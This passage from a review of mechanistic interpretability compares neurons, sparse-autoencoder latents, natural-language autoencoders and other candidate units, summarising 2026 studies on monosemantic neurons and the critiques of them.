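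A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every run raised the model's loss by 2.9%, so most of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations. Keeping 7.8% of activations is still much less sparse than the largest GPT-2 dictionary, which uses about 0.04% of its latents on an average input.

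Tigges and colleagues then traced what activates each neuron and which later parts of the network use its output, and grouped these patterns into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, while others had a few. One neuron responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

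- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time.
- Another test switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the researchers estimated could be undone.
- Text written from the description activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

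The 95% has the same weakness as the labelling test for meta-latents, because the passages that shouldn't activate the neuron were random text and so easy to rule out. The 73% is more informative, since the guesses have to be right about particular words and activation strengths. But it was measured on strong activations, and tolerable errors in one neuron could add up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

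Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It responds to two unrelated subjects, but its output is the same for both. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

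In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The test is fairly lenient, because a neuron that adds one concept on some inputs and an unrelated one on others would pass. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. A fact may therefore not correspond to any one unit, even if every neuron is readable.

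### What the neuron results leave open

Neel Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The Hindustan Times also reports his worry that researchers can learn something about what a neuron does without being sure they know everything it does, and that a harmless-looking neuron could contribute to a harmful plan when active together with another.

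If 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning, about 92,000 don't, so a partial picture might leave out a lot. Even the neurons with clear meanings may have joint effects that their separate descriptions miss. Ma and colleagues measured such effects for latents, and the same method could be used on neurons.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, by contrast, reports that even the neurons most important for a given concept consistently respond to others, but that different concepts tend to produce different strengths of activation, with little overlap. This suggests that the better unit would be a neuron within a certain range of activation strength. Tigges and colleagues instead separate a neuron's roles by its interactions with other parts of the network. For them, strength matters because the model depends more on stronger activations, and descriptions predict those more precisely.

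In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire results come from. The author suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, so a description that works only on familiar text would be of limited use.

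Finding that every neuron has one meaning wouldn't disprove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the calculation by Bricken and colleagues with four features and one neuron. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream without polysemantic neurons. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons write to a stream of 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons for each dimension. Their outputs can't all be at right angles, so even if every neuron had one meaning, someone reading the stream would still have to separate overlapping contributions.

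Neurons are more uniquely defined than latents because the network applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons would change the computation, so the set of neurons doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of dictionary size or random seed. It does depend on how the network was trained, and neurons matched less well than latents across the two models that Bricken and colleagues compared.

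Neurons also split as networks grow. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes, and a neuron that covers many kinds of car in a small model is replaced by neurons for particular cars in a larger one. This is much like feature splitting, except that the level of detail depends on the size of the network rather than the dictionary. A neuron can therefore be the right unit for explaining one model without being atomic.

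### Descriptions without a list of units

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, replace the dictionary with text. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The text can name a relation or an unusual combination without needing a latent for it. But training rewards the text as a whole for helping to rebuild the activation, so a description can do well even if some of its claims are false, and the describing model can add plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. Two different descriptions might also rebuild the same activation equally well. Descriptions are therefore best treated as hypotheses to check by other methods.

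### How the proposals compare

| Unit | Unique? | Complete? | Atomic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with several dimensions | The subspace can be, but not the axes within it | No, only some examples are known | Yes, by definition |
| Fillers and roles | No, several choices of vectors fit equally well | Nearly, on the tasks tested | Probably, since the parts recombine |
| Pieces of the weights | Depends on the data and the measure of simplicity | Yes, for the weights they divide | Only if the data separate the parts |
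| Neurons | Yes within one model, but not between training runs | For MLP layers only | Often one main role, but larger networks divide it |
| Plain-language descriptions | No | Unknown | Doesn't apply, as there are no fixed units |

Most of these proposals have difficulty identifying a unique set of units. Joshi and colleagues explain that observations can't determine the hidden factors that produced them without extra assumptions or data. Neurons avoid the problem because the network's design fixes the axes. The other methods need data in which one factor changes while the rest stay the same.

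Joshi and colleagues describe a type of SAE that learns from pairs of inputs and, under certain conditions, provably recovers the factors that differ between them, though not their order or scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the SAE can't separate them. One could test whether GPT-2 has a separate unit for "German" within Einstein by using pairs of texts that differ only in a physicist's nationality and seeing which candidate units change.
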